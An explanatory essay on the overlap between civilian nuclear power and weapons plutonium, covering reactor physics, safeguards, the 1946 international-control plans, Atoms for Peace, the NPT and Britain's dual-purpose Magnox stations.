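# Civilian Reactors and Weapons Plutonium: The Problem of Separating Peaceful from Military Aims

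## How reactors make plutonium and which choices matter

Plutonium is a radioactive metal that occurs in nature only in traces. Nuclear reactors make it from uranium while they produce heat, and governments have used it mainly as reactor fuel and as the explosive material in nuclear weapons. The bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945 contained plutonium from reactors it had built for that purpose. Reactors began to supply electricity about a decade later. Today's nuclear power stations work on the same physics, and every one that runs on uranium unavoidably makes plutonium.

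Nuclear power is therefore a standard example of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), an overview for the US Congress, much of the diplomacy around nuclear power concerns enrichment plants and plants that separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium enriched far enough is the other material states use to make nuclear weapons. Producing it requires no reactor, while plutonium must be made in a reactor and then extracted at a separation plant.

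A government that wants a bomb can therefore buy much of the same equipment as one that wants electricity, and give the same public reasons for it. To tell them apart, outsiders have to look at details, starting with what happens inside the fuel.

### From uranium-238 to plutonium-239

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits, releasing heat and a few more neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction at a steady rate and carries off the heat, which drives turbines in a power station.

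Many of the neutrons instead enter uranium-238 nuclei, turning them into unstable uranium-239. Uranium-239 emits an electron and becomes neptunium-239, which within days emits another and becomes plutonium-239. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology, calls this kind of conversion "transmutation" in its safeguards glossary (2022). It happens without anyone arranging it, and virtually all operating reactors produce plutonium-239 in varying amounts, according to the US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997). Some of this plutonium splits and adds to the reactor's output before the fuel is removed.

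The Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025) puts the make-up of used American fuel at about 95 percent uranium, 1 percent plutonium and 4 percent fission products, the fragments of split nuclei. The American stock of used fuel grows by some 2,200 tonnes a year, which implies roughly 22 tonnes of new plutonium. The IAEA's planning threshold for plutonium, its "significant quantity", is 8 kg, which its glossary defines as the approximate amount for which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device. The figure allows for losses in manufacture, and the IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass. American power stations therefore produce more than 2,500 significant quantities a year as a by-product. The presence of plutonium in a country's used fuel is, on its own, almost no evidence of the country's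 intentions.

While fuel remains in the reactor, some plutonium-239 nuclei absorb another neutron without splitting and become plutonium-240, and some of those go on to become plutonium-241 and plutonium-242. The longer the fuel is exposed to neutrons, the more of these heavier isotopes build up, according to the US Department of Energy. Engineers track this process by burnup, the energy drawn from fuel before an operator removes it. Plutonium from low-burnup fuel contains a higher share of plutonium-239 than the more mixed plutonium from high-burnup fuel.

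Weapon designers prefer plutonium-239 because the heavier isotopes produce more heat, penetrating radiation and stray neutrons, all of which make the material less convenient to use. This is why plutonium is commonly sorted into grades by its share of plutonium-240. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) gives the usual boundaries as below 7 percent for weapons-grade and 19 percent or more for reactor-grade, with fuel-grade in between.

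These boundaries are conventions, and nothing physical changes abruptly at 7 or 19 percent. The US Department of Energy states that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes can be used in a weapon, though some are less convenient or efficient than others. The IAEA applies the same 8 kg figure to all of them, except for material that is at least 80 percent plutonium-238, a rare isotope that gives off a lot of heat. There is a long-running dispute over how much protection a reactor-grade label offers in practice, and it matters most for Japan.

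### Why spent fuel is hard to use

Spent fuel is fuel that an operator has removed from a reactor, and its plutonium is mixed with fission products that make it dangerous to approach. The National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023), a chapter of a study by the main US scientific advisory body, assesses how well this radiation protects the plutonium from theft. Regulators have long treated fuel as "self-protecting" if it gives a dose of 100 rem an hour at about a metre. A few hours' exposure at that rate could kill. A standard fuel assembly, the bundle of rods that an operator handles as one unit, contains 4 to 5 kg of plutonium, so two assemblies hold a significant quantity. An assembly stays above the 100-rem threshold for well over a century. Some analysts think that dose is too low to stop a determined thief and prefer a threshold ten times higher, which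 an assembly exceeds for less than 50 years.

The radiation barrier protects spent fuel mainly against thieves. A government with shielded buildings and remote handling equipment can deal with the radiation, but it also needs a plant that can take the fuel apart chemically. Without such a plant, the plutonium in spent fuel is of no use for weapons, according to a discussion of new reactor models by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Separating plutonium and uranium from spent fuel is called reprocessing. The plutonium it produces is no longer mixed with the waste that made it hard to handle.

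The IAEA roughly estimates that a state could turn plutonium in spent fuel into finished metal components for a weapon in one to three months. Starting from a separated plutonium compound would take one to three weeks, and starting from plutonium metal would take seven to ten days. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested every facility it needs, so they are closer to worst cases than to forecasts. The IAEA uses them to determine how quickly inspectors must notice that material is missing. If a country keeps its plutonium in spent fuel, the rest of the world has months of warning, rather than the weeks it may have if the country stores separated plutonium.

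Mixing the plutonium back into uranium gives only limited protection. Unirradiated MOX fuel, which combines the oxides of both metals, falls into the same one-to-three-week class as separated compounds. France promotes a form of reprocessing that never yields pure plutonium, and Japan blends uranium into its product inside the plant. *Time for Nuclear Recycling?* (Pochon 2026) presents such changes mainly as a defence against theft by terrorists, which seems right. The National Academies point out that chemical separation can reverse the dilution, and a state that owns a reprocessing plant has the chemists to do it.

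### The choices, and the civilian case for each

Analysts assessing a civilian programme look first at the reactor and its fuel. Most reactors contain a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. Light-water reactors use ordinary water, which absorbs enough neutrons that the fuel must be slightly enriched to compensate, generally to between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235. Heavy water, in which each hydrogen atom has an extra neutron, and very pure graphite absorb far fewer neutrons, so a reactor that uses either can run on natural uranium.

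A country that has uranium but no enrichment plant can fuel natural-uranium reactors itself, without relying on a foreign supplier who might cut it off. Canada developed its CANDU heavy-water reactors on this basis and has no nuclear weapons. The same independence also frees a government from outside pressure if it decides to use the reactor to make plutonium for weapons, and La Radioactivité's *Plutonium way*, a page from French nuclear physicists, calls heavy-water reactors the method of choice for weapons-grade plutonium. Graphite and heavy-water designs therefore have more weapons potential than light-water designs. The IAEA's rules reflect this concern by requiring states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement for wider inspection, to report exports of reactor-quality graphite and heavy water above set amounts, although neither is a nuclear material.

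Choosing light-water reactors, however, makes a country dependent on enriched fuel, and a country that dislikes this dependence has a respectable reason to build an enrichment plant. The risks of graphite reactors also vary by design. Some new designs use uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, and for these the National Academies worry at least as much about the fresh fuel as about the plutonium.

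How a reactor is refuelled also matters. A light-water reactor has to shut down before its fuel can be changed, and if it is under international inspection, inspectors attend the shutdown and count what goes in and out. CANDU reactors are refuelled while they run. This is convenient for the utility, because a reactor on natural uranium needs fresh fuel often and the plant can go on earning money during refuelling. It also makes inspection harder, because fuel moves all the time, the operator has more freedom over how long each piece stays in, and there is no pause for a full count. Refuelling during operation therefore raises weapons potential, but by how much depends on the rest of the design. The same National Academies chapter examines a planned reactor whose fuel consists of some 220,000 small balls that circulate continuously. Keeping account of them would be hard, but each spent ball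 would hold so little plutonium that a significant quantity would take more than 60,000 of them.

The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the higher its burnup and the less attractive its plutonium is for weapons, so early removal favours weapons-grade plutonium. Commercial incentives mostly support non-proliferation, because a utility wants as much energy as it can get from the fuel it has paid for. It removes fuel when accumulated fission products absorb so many neutrons that the fuel no longer produces heat economically. Operators may also remove fuel early for reasons unrelated to weapons, such as leaking rods, a plant closing ahead of schedule, or research reactor experiments in which energy output hardly matters. An inspector would want an explanation for a pattern of early discharge from a power station, though there may well be an innocent one.

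Breeder reactors make peaceful and military aims especially hard to separate because they are designed to produce more fissile material than they consume. The civilian argument for them is that they can use the 99.3 percent of natural uranium that ordinary reactors mostly leave unused. Pochon, who spent his career in the French nuclear programme and has some sympathy for recycling, recalls that France invested heavily in reprocessing after the 1973 oil crisis, hoping to fuel a fleet of breeders and secure long-term energy independence. Its large prototype, Superphénix, joined the grid in 1986 and closed in 1997. Breeders increase weapons potential because their fuel cycle normally requires separating the plutonium they breed before it can be used as fuel. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that the economics have never justified breeders and that no country has developed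 a commercially suitable one. This weakens the civilian rationale today, but it does not show that the French planners of the 1970s, who expected uranium to run short, were insincere.

All of these choices matter less than what a country does with its spent fuel. In the once-through cycle, the fuel goes into storage and eventually, if plans hold, into a deep repository, as Finland and Sweden have chosen to do. In the closed cycle, a plant reprocesses the fuel and the plutonium returns to reactors. Reprocessing removes the radiation barrier that direct disposal leaves around the plutonium. The National Academies conclude that fuel cycles with reprocessing pose greater risks of both proliferation and terrorism.

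Supporters of reprocessing have serious civilian arguments. Spent fuel still holds most of the energy potential of the original uranium. Removing plutonium and other long-lived elements could shorten the time the remaining waste stays dangerous, provided that reactors then consume the extracted material. A country without uranium mines also gains some security of supply. But reprocessing plants are expensive and uranium has stayed cheap, which Pochon gives as the main reason no country except France has reprocessed at scale. About 15 percent of the roughly 10,500 tonnes of fuel that the world's reactors discharge each year is reprocessed. Pochon also notes that most states with the technology first acquired it for weapons.

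Even this modest activity has left a large stock of separated plutonium. The Congressional Research Service, using figures from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, reports a world total of 560 tonnes at the end of 2022. States had 140 tonnes available for weapons. The other 420 tonnes were counted separately because they came from outside weapons programmes, fell under commitments against weapons use, or were not in a directly suitable form.

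The argument has resumed in the United States, which gave up commercial reprocessing in the 1970s. According to Power Magazine, an executive order President Trump signed in May 2025 made recycling and reprocessing national policy. A year later, Scott Roecker, a former official of the US nuclear security administration, objected that the reusable fuel is not worth the separated plutonium that comes with it (Rorie, 2026, *Reprocessing “not ready for primetime” and poses proliferation concerns, Roecker says*).

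### Why a design alone rarely proves intent

Each of these choices has a civilian argument behind it, so equipment alone seldom shows what a government wants. *Civilian Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Bunn, 2001) briefly describes the example of Sweden, which in the 1950s ran a single programme for energy and weapons, built around heavy-water reactors. The reactors fell behind schedule, and the United States offered light-water technology and fuel under inspection. Swedish industry accepted and lost interest in heavy water, which left any further work on it without a civilian rationale. By the mid-1960s the weapons effort had ended for lack of political support. Industry had wanted the heavy-water reactors for electricity while others in the same programme wanted them for plutonium, so an observer could not have identified a single purpose from the blueprints.

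A poor fit between a country's equipment and its stated need is some evidence of its intentions, especially when combined with secrecy. In 1983 Argentina announced that it had enriched uranium at a secret plant. The government said the purpose was peaceful, but Bunn observes that Argentina's reactors did not require enriched fuel, which was grounds for suspicion though not proof. Bunn believes the programme was driven by a weapons effort, which ended in the same decade after a civilian government took office. He concludes from the wider record that security, political and bureaucratic factors affect decisions about nuclear weapons more than the availability of technology does. If he is right, a technical assessment can establish how quickly and visibly a country could build weapons, but is much less useful for judging whether it intends to.

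### The treaty and the inspectors

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, sets the legal boundary between peaceful and military nuclear programmes. Nearly every state belongs to it. Five members may possess nuclear weapons because they exploded one before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of their nuclear material. The treaty affirms every party's right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and does not forbid members to own a heavy-water reactor, a breeder or a reprocessing plant. A government can therefore make any of the choices above while complying with the treaty.

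The IAEA's Statute, which took effect in 1957, directs it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not serve any military purpose. The agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use through safeguards, which consist of accounting, monitoring and inspection. In most countries, safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities, and the IAEA looks for declared material that has gone missing, undeclared production at known sites, and entire activities that the state has hidden.

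Safeguards cover less elsewhere. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, they apply only to particular items and facilities. In the five nuclear-weapon states, they apply at facilities that the IAEA selects from a list the government offers. As a result, the IAEA could conclude for 2024 only that safeguarded material at the selected facilities in those five states had remained in peaceful activities or that the governments had withdrawn it as their agreements allow. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes this finding.

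Safeguards also work better at reactors, where inspectors can count the large fuel assemblies, than at reprocessing plants. Reprocessing is the step that matters most for weapons, but it is among the hardest to verify because the plants handle plutonium in bulk, as liquids and powders, and small measurement errors add up. The National Academies report that the material unaccounted for at an industrial plant can amount to many significant quantities even without theft or diversion. The IAEA therefore has to add cameras, seals and other checks to its bookkeeping.

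The IAEA acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance. It aims to give credible assurance and to create a risk of early detection that might deter a government from trying to obtain material for a weapon. To plan its work in a country under full safeguards, it maps every technically plausible path to such material, without judging whether the government intends to take any of them.

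## From the 1946 control plan to Atoms for Peace

When the US government first studied how to keep atomic energy peaceful, its advisers also began with inspection, but they soon decided that it would not be enough on its own. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for talks at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Acheson's committee gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity and development agency. One was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three came from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. That March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed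 that an international body should own the dangerous parts of the industry outright.

### The case against relying on inspection

Many people at the time wanted to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check that countries complied. The consultants objected that peaceful and military development are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If a treaty let a country run a plutonium-producing reactor for heat or electricity but forbade it to put the plutonium in a bomb, an honest government and a dishonest one could run that reactor in much the same way for years. The treaty would therefore depend largely on the government's word.

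Some of their reasons were technical. Inspectors would have to cover every stage of every possible route from the mine to the weapon, because no single check was reliable enough. They would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, since they could not search properly for a kind of factory they had never heard of. An agency that did only police work would fall behind as the technology changed.

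The consultants gave more weight to the human difficulties. By one estimate, guarding a single enrichment plant against diversion would take 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Americans would resent this as much as anyone, and few able engineers would want to spend their careers as inspectors. Inspection could also worsen the rivalry, because the inspectors' questions would keep governments suspicious of each other, and a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

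### Making the activity illegal, whatever its purpose

The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and also its thorium, which reactors can convert into another weapons material. It would run the mines, the enrichment plants, the plutonium-producing reactors and the separation plants, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do other nuclear work under licence.

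This scheme's great attraction is that it makes intent irrelevant. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to work out what the ore is for. Under the scheme, only the Authority may mine uranium, so any other mine is a violation. As Barnard and colleagues put it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Inspection would still matter, but it would be much easier because the Authority's own engineers would do much of it during their ordinary work and could choose plant designs that made accounting simple.

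One weakness of the plan was that the plants had to be located in some country, whose government could seize them. The consultants admitted that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token force. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar facilities of their own. NuclearPolicy101 (2025), a set of course materials on nuclear policy, lists this reliance on dispersal to deter atomic war among the report's radical ideas. The proposal amounts to a form of deterrence, since several countries could start making bombs and each would know that the others could follow.

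### "Safe", "dangerous" and "denatured"

The plan depended on separating the activities that nations could keep from those they had to give up. Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved one of three problems, either as it stood or after subtle alterations: obtaining the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in suitable quality and quantity, or turning them into weapons. Mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though it is only an early step toward a bomb. An activity was safe if, under only light supervision, it could not physically contribute to weapons, whatever the operator wanted.

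Radioactive tracers for medicine and research were clearly safe, and so were small research reactors that produced too little plutonium to matter. The consultants also wanted to leave nations some large power reactors, relying on a proposal to "denature" the fuel by adding an isotope that spoils it for explosives but leaves it usable in a reactor. The added isotope behaves almost identically to the fissile isotope in chemical reactions, so a reprocessing plant cannot remove it. The consultants thought a government that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

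Even on these assumptions, the safe reactors depended on fuel from dangerous plants, which would generate about as much power as the safe ones. An international monopoly would therefore have produced roughly half of the world's nuclear electricity. The consultants also expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to change as knowledge grew, and wanted the Authority to keep revising it.

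Hopes for denaturing shrank within weeks. Newspaper readers had taken it to mean that governments could make atomic fuel harmless, and Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, gathered twelve of its scientists to correct them. They concluded in a statement, released in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), that denaturing would help but could not by itself remove the danger. In some cases it would only make a weapon less effective. Building a plant to reverse denaturing would probably take one to three years, but a country that already had such a plant might need only months. Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, another consultant, signed the statement.

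Denaturing has worked reasonably well for uranium. Light-water reactor fuel is in effect denatured because most of it is uranium-238, and making it usable in a weapon takes an enrichment plant. The method has worked badly for plutonium because, as the US Department of Energy later stated, the heavier isotopes that were supposed to spoil it do not prevent its use in a weapon. By the consultants' test, most of today's power reactors would probably count as dangerous.

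### What Baruch changed and why Moscow refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present an American plan. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up US weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. In *The Baruch Plan*, a speech to the UN commission on 14 June, Baruch (1946) kept most of the consultants' scheme, including the Authority, its control of raw materials and the dispersal of plants. He loosened the ownership requirement to "managerial control or ownership", and said the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing.

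Baruch's main addition was a set of treaty penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that there would be little time for debate, because he estimated that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The argument is reasonable, but the only sanction with much force against a great power would have been war, and a voting rule could not have made a war easier to start or win.

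The order of events was at least as awkward as the veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Baruch was only partly responsible for this, since the consultants had also left the date open and wanted the Authority to begin with a survey of raw materials. So the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign geologists while the United States still had the world's only atomic bombs.

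Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. His convention would have required states to destroy all atomic weapons, finished or unfinished, within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the American plan as a way to preserve the US monopoly. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center publication which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that the Soviet position then softened a little. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the veto would presumably have applied.

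On 30 December, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune). The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

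Soviet diplomats continued to object to international ownership itself. A parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand records Andrei Vyshinsky's complaints that it denied the sovereignty of states and that the control body "could very easily paralyse the development of many countries". The second complaint had some merit, because an authority in which the United States and its friends had a majority would have decided where reactors were built and therefore who got the electricity. The Soviet Union already had its own bomb by the time a defender of the plan promised, in a United Nations debate, that nuclear fuel would be removed from American and Soviet weapons at exactly the same moment.

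Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash weapons programme in August 1945, and Holloway quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would not have given it up and did not expect Truman to disarm either. No government ever tried international ownership, so the plan's failure is little evidence of whether such ownership could have worked technically. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, are among those who have studied the episode for lessons about artificial intelligence.

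### Eisenhower's offer

By late 1953 the American monopoly was gone. Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace Speech*, told the UN General Assembly on 8 December that the knowledge held by several nations would eventually reach others, "possibly all others". He proposed that governments with nuclear stockpiles give some of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which would guard it and allot it to peaceful work in medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. Eisenhower was offering to help nations begin peaceful nuclear work, whereas the consultants of 1946 had wanted to take the dangerous activities out of national hands. He recommended the scheme partly because it could start without the quarrels that came with any attempt at complete worldwide inspection.

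Officials had several reasons to think that promotion would serve control, the most direct being that donated material could not go into bombs. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), lecture notes by the non-proliferation specialist Henry Sokolski, traces this reasoning to a calculation about Soviet strength. US analysts thought the Soviet Union would attack only when it could destroy 100 leading American cities. They expected about half its bombs to reach their targets, so they put the danger point at 200 bombs, which they forecast for mid-1954. A shared pool of donated material might slow the growth of the Soviet arsenal, and equal contributions would take a smaller share of the US stockpile because it was larger.

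The speech also had a diplomatic motive. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential draft from 1956, credits it with countering a successful Soviet campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons. The *History* also describes the hope that modest cooperation would improve the atmosphere for disarmament talks. A country that accepted American reactors and fuel would also have to accept American conditions.

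The Soviet government soon identified the flaw in Atoms for Peace. In a note he handed to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in April 1954, Molotov pointed out that generating electricity from atomic energy on an industrial scale also produces weapons material, so spreading peaceful uses could increase the world's supply. The American consultants had made a similar argument in 1946. The United States replied that safeguards could prevent diversion from power reactors and that some peaceful uses involved no weapons-grade material.

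Eisenhower's offer did not explicitly mention safeguards, and detailed ones came later. A draft statute for the new agency, circulated in March 1955, allowed for some inspection but did not list it among the agency's functions. Experts from six countries, including the Soviet Union, met in Geneva that August to discuss how to prevent diversion. By October the Soviet government was asking for agency inspectors, with due regard for sovereignty, and American officials then wrote a fuller control system for the statute. Meanwhile, Baruch had complained to Dulles that the control problem no longer seemed to be under active consideration.

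### What the programme spread

Congress had rewritten the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to permit cooperation with other countries. A US government paper in the ICAAD archive lists agreements with 37 nations, covering information and help with research and power reactors. It also reports scores of foreign students in American technical schools. According to Physics Today's *Atoms for Peace Proposal* (1955), the United States also offered the future agency 100 kg of reactor fuel and complete technical libraries. Recipients promised to use the help only for peaceful purposes and generally accepted inspection, at first by the supplier and later, in many cases, by the IAEA.

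Political competition drove some of this generosity. The Soviet Union had its own aid programme and intended to expand it. Gerard Smith, Dulles's adviser on atomic matters, suggested that the benefits of letting foreigners take part in a demonstration reactor might justify the necessary declassification. He expected a reactor in Puerto Rico to be extremely well received in Latin America.

The IAEA opened in 1957, but it never became the large bank of weapons material that Eisenhower had described. It instead promoted nuclear technology and inspected some of it. Another American paper in the ICAAD archive acknowledges that Eisenhower's hopes for disarmament had not been fulfilled, while praising the scientific cooperation. According to diplomatic instructions published by the National Security Archive, Washington had to lobby other members to approve even the agency's basic safeguards principles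 for inspection, which India and other developing countries resisted.

### The dispute over promotion

Critics of Atoms for Peace say that it spread the means of making plutonium faster than any means of controlling it. Their strongest support comes from an official of the time, Harold Knapp, an analyst at the US Atomic Energy Commission. He showed the State Department a draft paper in October 1955, which is summarised in a memorandum in the National Security Archive's *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955). Knapp thought the main threat would come from wider knowledge of power reactors and plutonium separation, and he worried less about the fuel that the United States sent abroad. He did not think weapons capability was a remote prospect in countries such as the Netherlands, Israel and Argentina. Safeguards on American fuel could not deal with this, because they could not remove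 the knowledge engineers had gained. The critics' standard example is India, which used a research reactor supplied for peaceful purposes to make the plutonium for its 1974 explosion.

Defenders reply that the knowledge was spreading anyway. The consultants of 1946 had written that competent scientists everywhere knew the principal findings behind the bomb, and they expected the American monopoly to fade within five to twenty years. Knapp's own paper gives this argument some support, observing that an industrial country could by then learn about plutonium separation from published sources. If the United States had refused to help, other suppliers might have helped with fewer conditions, or countries might have built their own reactors without inspection. Sweden's turn from heavy-water reactors to inspected American light-water technology suggests that an attractive offer could draw a country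 away from a more dangerous path.

The defenders make a persuasive case for sharing, but a less persuasive one for what was shared and how soon. An American refusal could not have kept reactors out of other countries for long, but that did not require Washington to train so many specialists or sign so many agreements before it had settled what inspectors would do. Supplying light-water reactors with fuel that the recipient could not make gave the supplier continuing leverage, while training the recipient's specialists in plutonium chemistry gave it almost none.

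### The bargain in the NPT

Official concern about the spread of nuclear power grew over the following decade, according to the National Security Archive's (2019) introduction to its documents from 1954 to 1968. The NPT, which came at the end of that period, kept the Atoms for Peace approach but greatly broadened inspection. Under Article III, safeguards on members without nuclear weapons cover even material they produce for themselves. Members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to such states only if safeguards apply. The article also requires the IAEA to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development.

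In return for giving up the bomb, states could keep a civilian nuclear industry and expect help with it. Article IV describes peaceful nuclear energy as an "inalienable right" and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article II limits this right by banning the manufacture of weapons, and governments disagree about whether the right covers enrichment and reprocessing in every case.

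Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946, a national reprocessing plant would have been a violation as soon as construction began. The NPT allows such a plant if the government declares it, accepts inspection and has no weapons purpose, so its legality again depends partly on intent. The treaty also does not define how much preparation counts as manufacturing a weapon. A government can build up a stock of separated plutonium under safeguards and train people to handle it without breaking its obligations. Analysts call it hedging when a government keeps the ability to build weapons fairly quickly without deciding to build them. If it does decide to build them, it may lawfully leave the treaty on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

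## Britain: power stations that also made plutonium for weapons

Outsiders knew that Britain wanted a bomb. The government approved a weapons programme in January 1947, and the NPT later recognised Britain as one of its five nuclear-weapon states. The purpose of a particular British reactor was harder to establish, because several supplied both the national grid and the weapons programme. Analysts now ask what purpose China's breeder reactors serve.

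### Calder Hall and Chapelcross

Taylor (2016) explains in *August 27, 1956* that Britain based its first bombs on plutonium because it could not yet enrich uranium. Officials thought water-cooled reactors too dangerous, so engineers built two air-cooled ones, known as piles, at Windscale in north-west England. The piles made plutonium but no electricity, and their production ended in 1957 after one caught fire.

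By then Calder Hall, on the same site, had begun to take over. The first of its four reactors started in 1956, and Chapelcross in southern Scotland followed in 1958 with four more of the same design. They used natural uranium fuel and a graphite moderator, and gas carried away the heat to make steam for turbines. Engineers called the type Magnox, after the magnesium alloy around the fuel. North Korea later built a small reactor of similar design. Both British stations belonged to the Atomic Energy Authority, a state body that handled civil and military work together.

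Fuel must be removed early to make weapons-grade plutonium, so a station making it uses and reprocesses more fuel for the same amount of electricity. According to the Ministry of Defence's 2000 account, *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, the Authority could not optimise the reactors for both plutonium and electricity at once, so it alternated. When the weapons programme needed no plutonium, the Authority ran the reactors to suit the grid, and they produced large amounts of reactor-grade plutonium, which in Britain means anything with more than 8 percent plutonium-240. An outsider would have needed the fuel records or samples of the fuel to tell whether plutonium or electricity had priority in a given year.

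There is good evidence that plutonium was the main reason for building these stations. In June 1955 the government announced six reactors beyond the two already under construction at Calder Hall. The minister Nigel Birch told Parliament they would provide "additional fissile material for military purposes as well as electricity" (Hansard, 1955). They would be exact replicas of the first two, although engineers already expected improved versions to produce cheaper power. That choice makes most sense if the government cared more about speed than about the price of electricity. A November 1955 article on the site in *The Engineer* described electricity as "a by-product in the production of plutonium". Even so, Calder Hall generated electricity until 2003, according to World Nuclear News' *UK marks 60th anniversary of Calder Hall*.

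### What the public was told

People often call the electricity a cover for the bomb without distinguishing three different situations, and Calder Hall went through something like all three. A government may conceal a plant's military purpose, state both purposes openly, or put the military purpose on record while presenting the plant to the public as civilian, which makes money and consent easier to obtain.

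The argument that the government concealed the reactors' military purpose rests on early statements that gave no hint of weapons. In January 1953, the government described a possible power reactor whose plutonium "could be used as fuel for further reactors" (Hansard, 1953). That November, the Minister of Supply, Duncan Sandys, told the Commons that an "experimental power station" was under construction at Calder Hall (Hansard, 1953).

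In February 1955, more than a year before Calder Hall opened, the UK Government's *A Programme of Nuclear Power* (1955), the policy paper that launched the civil programme, described the station as designed "to produce fissile material for military purposes as well as electricity". Periscope Film, a vendor of old newsreels, is therefore wrong to repeat the popular claim that the government admitted the military purpose only five years after building the station.

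No speaker mentioned plutonium at the opening of Calder Hall on 17 October 1956, according to the speeches printed in The London Gazette (1956). R. A. Butler, the senior minister present, talked about the shortage of coal and said that Calder Hall and its twin would together light a town of a million people. In her reply, the Queen spoke of a "terrifying weapon of destruction" now harnessed for the common good. A newsreel commentary preserved by Learning on Screen celebrated the atom's "peaceful promise". Anyone who had read the policy paper knew that the station also made plutonium for weapons, but most people who saw the newsreel probably did not.

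After 1955 the government was mainly hiding how much plutonium the stations made. Until the late 1990s the Ministry of Defence kept even their reactor-grade plutonium away from inspectors, although it had no use for this material in weapons. It did this because anyone who knew the amount of reactor-grade plutonium and the capabilities of the reactors could have estimated how much weapons-grade plutonium they had made.

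### Military options in the civil stations

The 1955 policy paper also proposed twelve stations for the public electricity authorities, with a total capacity of 1,500 to 2,000 megawatts by 1965. Ministers justified them by citing the growing demand for power and the difficulty of mining enough coal. In October 1955, a minister assured the Commons that the stations' main purpose would be to generate electricity (Hansard, 1955).

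Plutonium was also important to the economic case for civil nuclear power. The UK Government estimated that nuclear electricity would cost about 0.6 old pence a unit, roughly the same as electricity from new coal-fired stations. This included a credit for the stations' plutonium, worth "many thousands of pounds a kilogram", without which the cost would have been substantially higher. The estimate assumed that all the plutonium would go to civil uses, chiefly as fuel for later reactors, and that the fuel plants already built for the military would at first serve both programmes. The civil programme therefore depended on reprocessing before anyone proposed using its plutonium in bombs.

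That proposal came in June 1958. The Central Electricity Generating Board, which was to own the stations in England and Wales, had agreed to modify Hinkley Point and the next two stations in its programme so that they could supply plutonium suitable for weapons "should the need arise". Reginald Maudling, the minister who announced this to the Commons, called it a valuable insurance at comparatively small cost (Hansard, 1958). Roy Mason, a Labour MP, called it "a disgusting imposition" on a peaceful programme.

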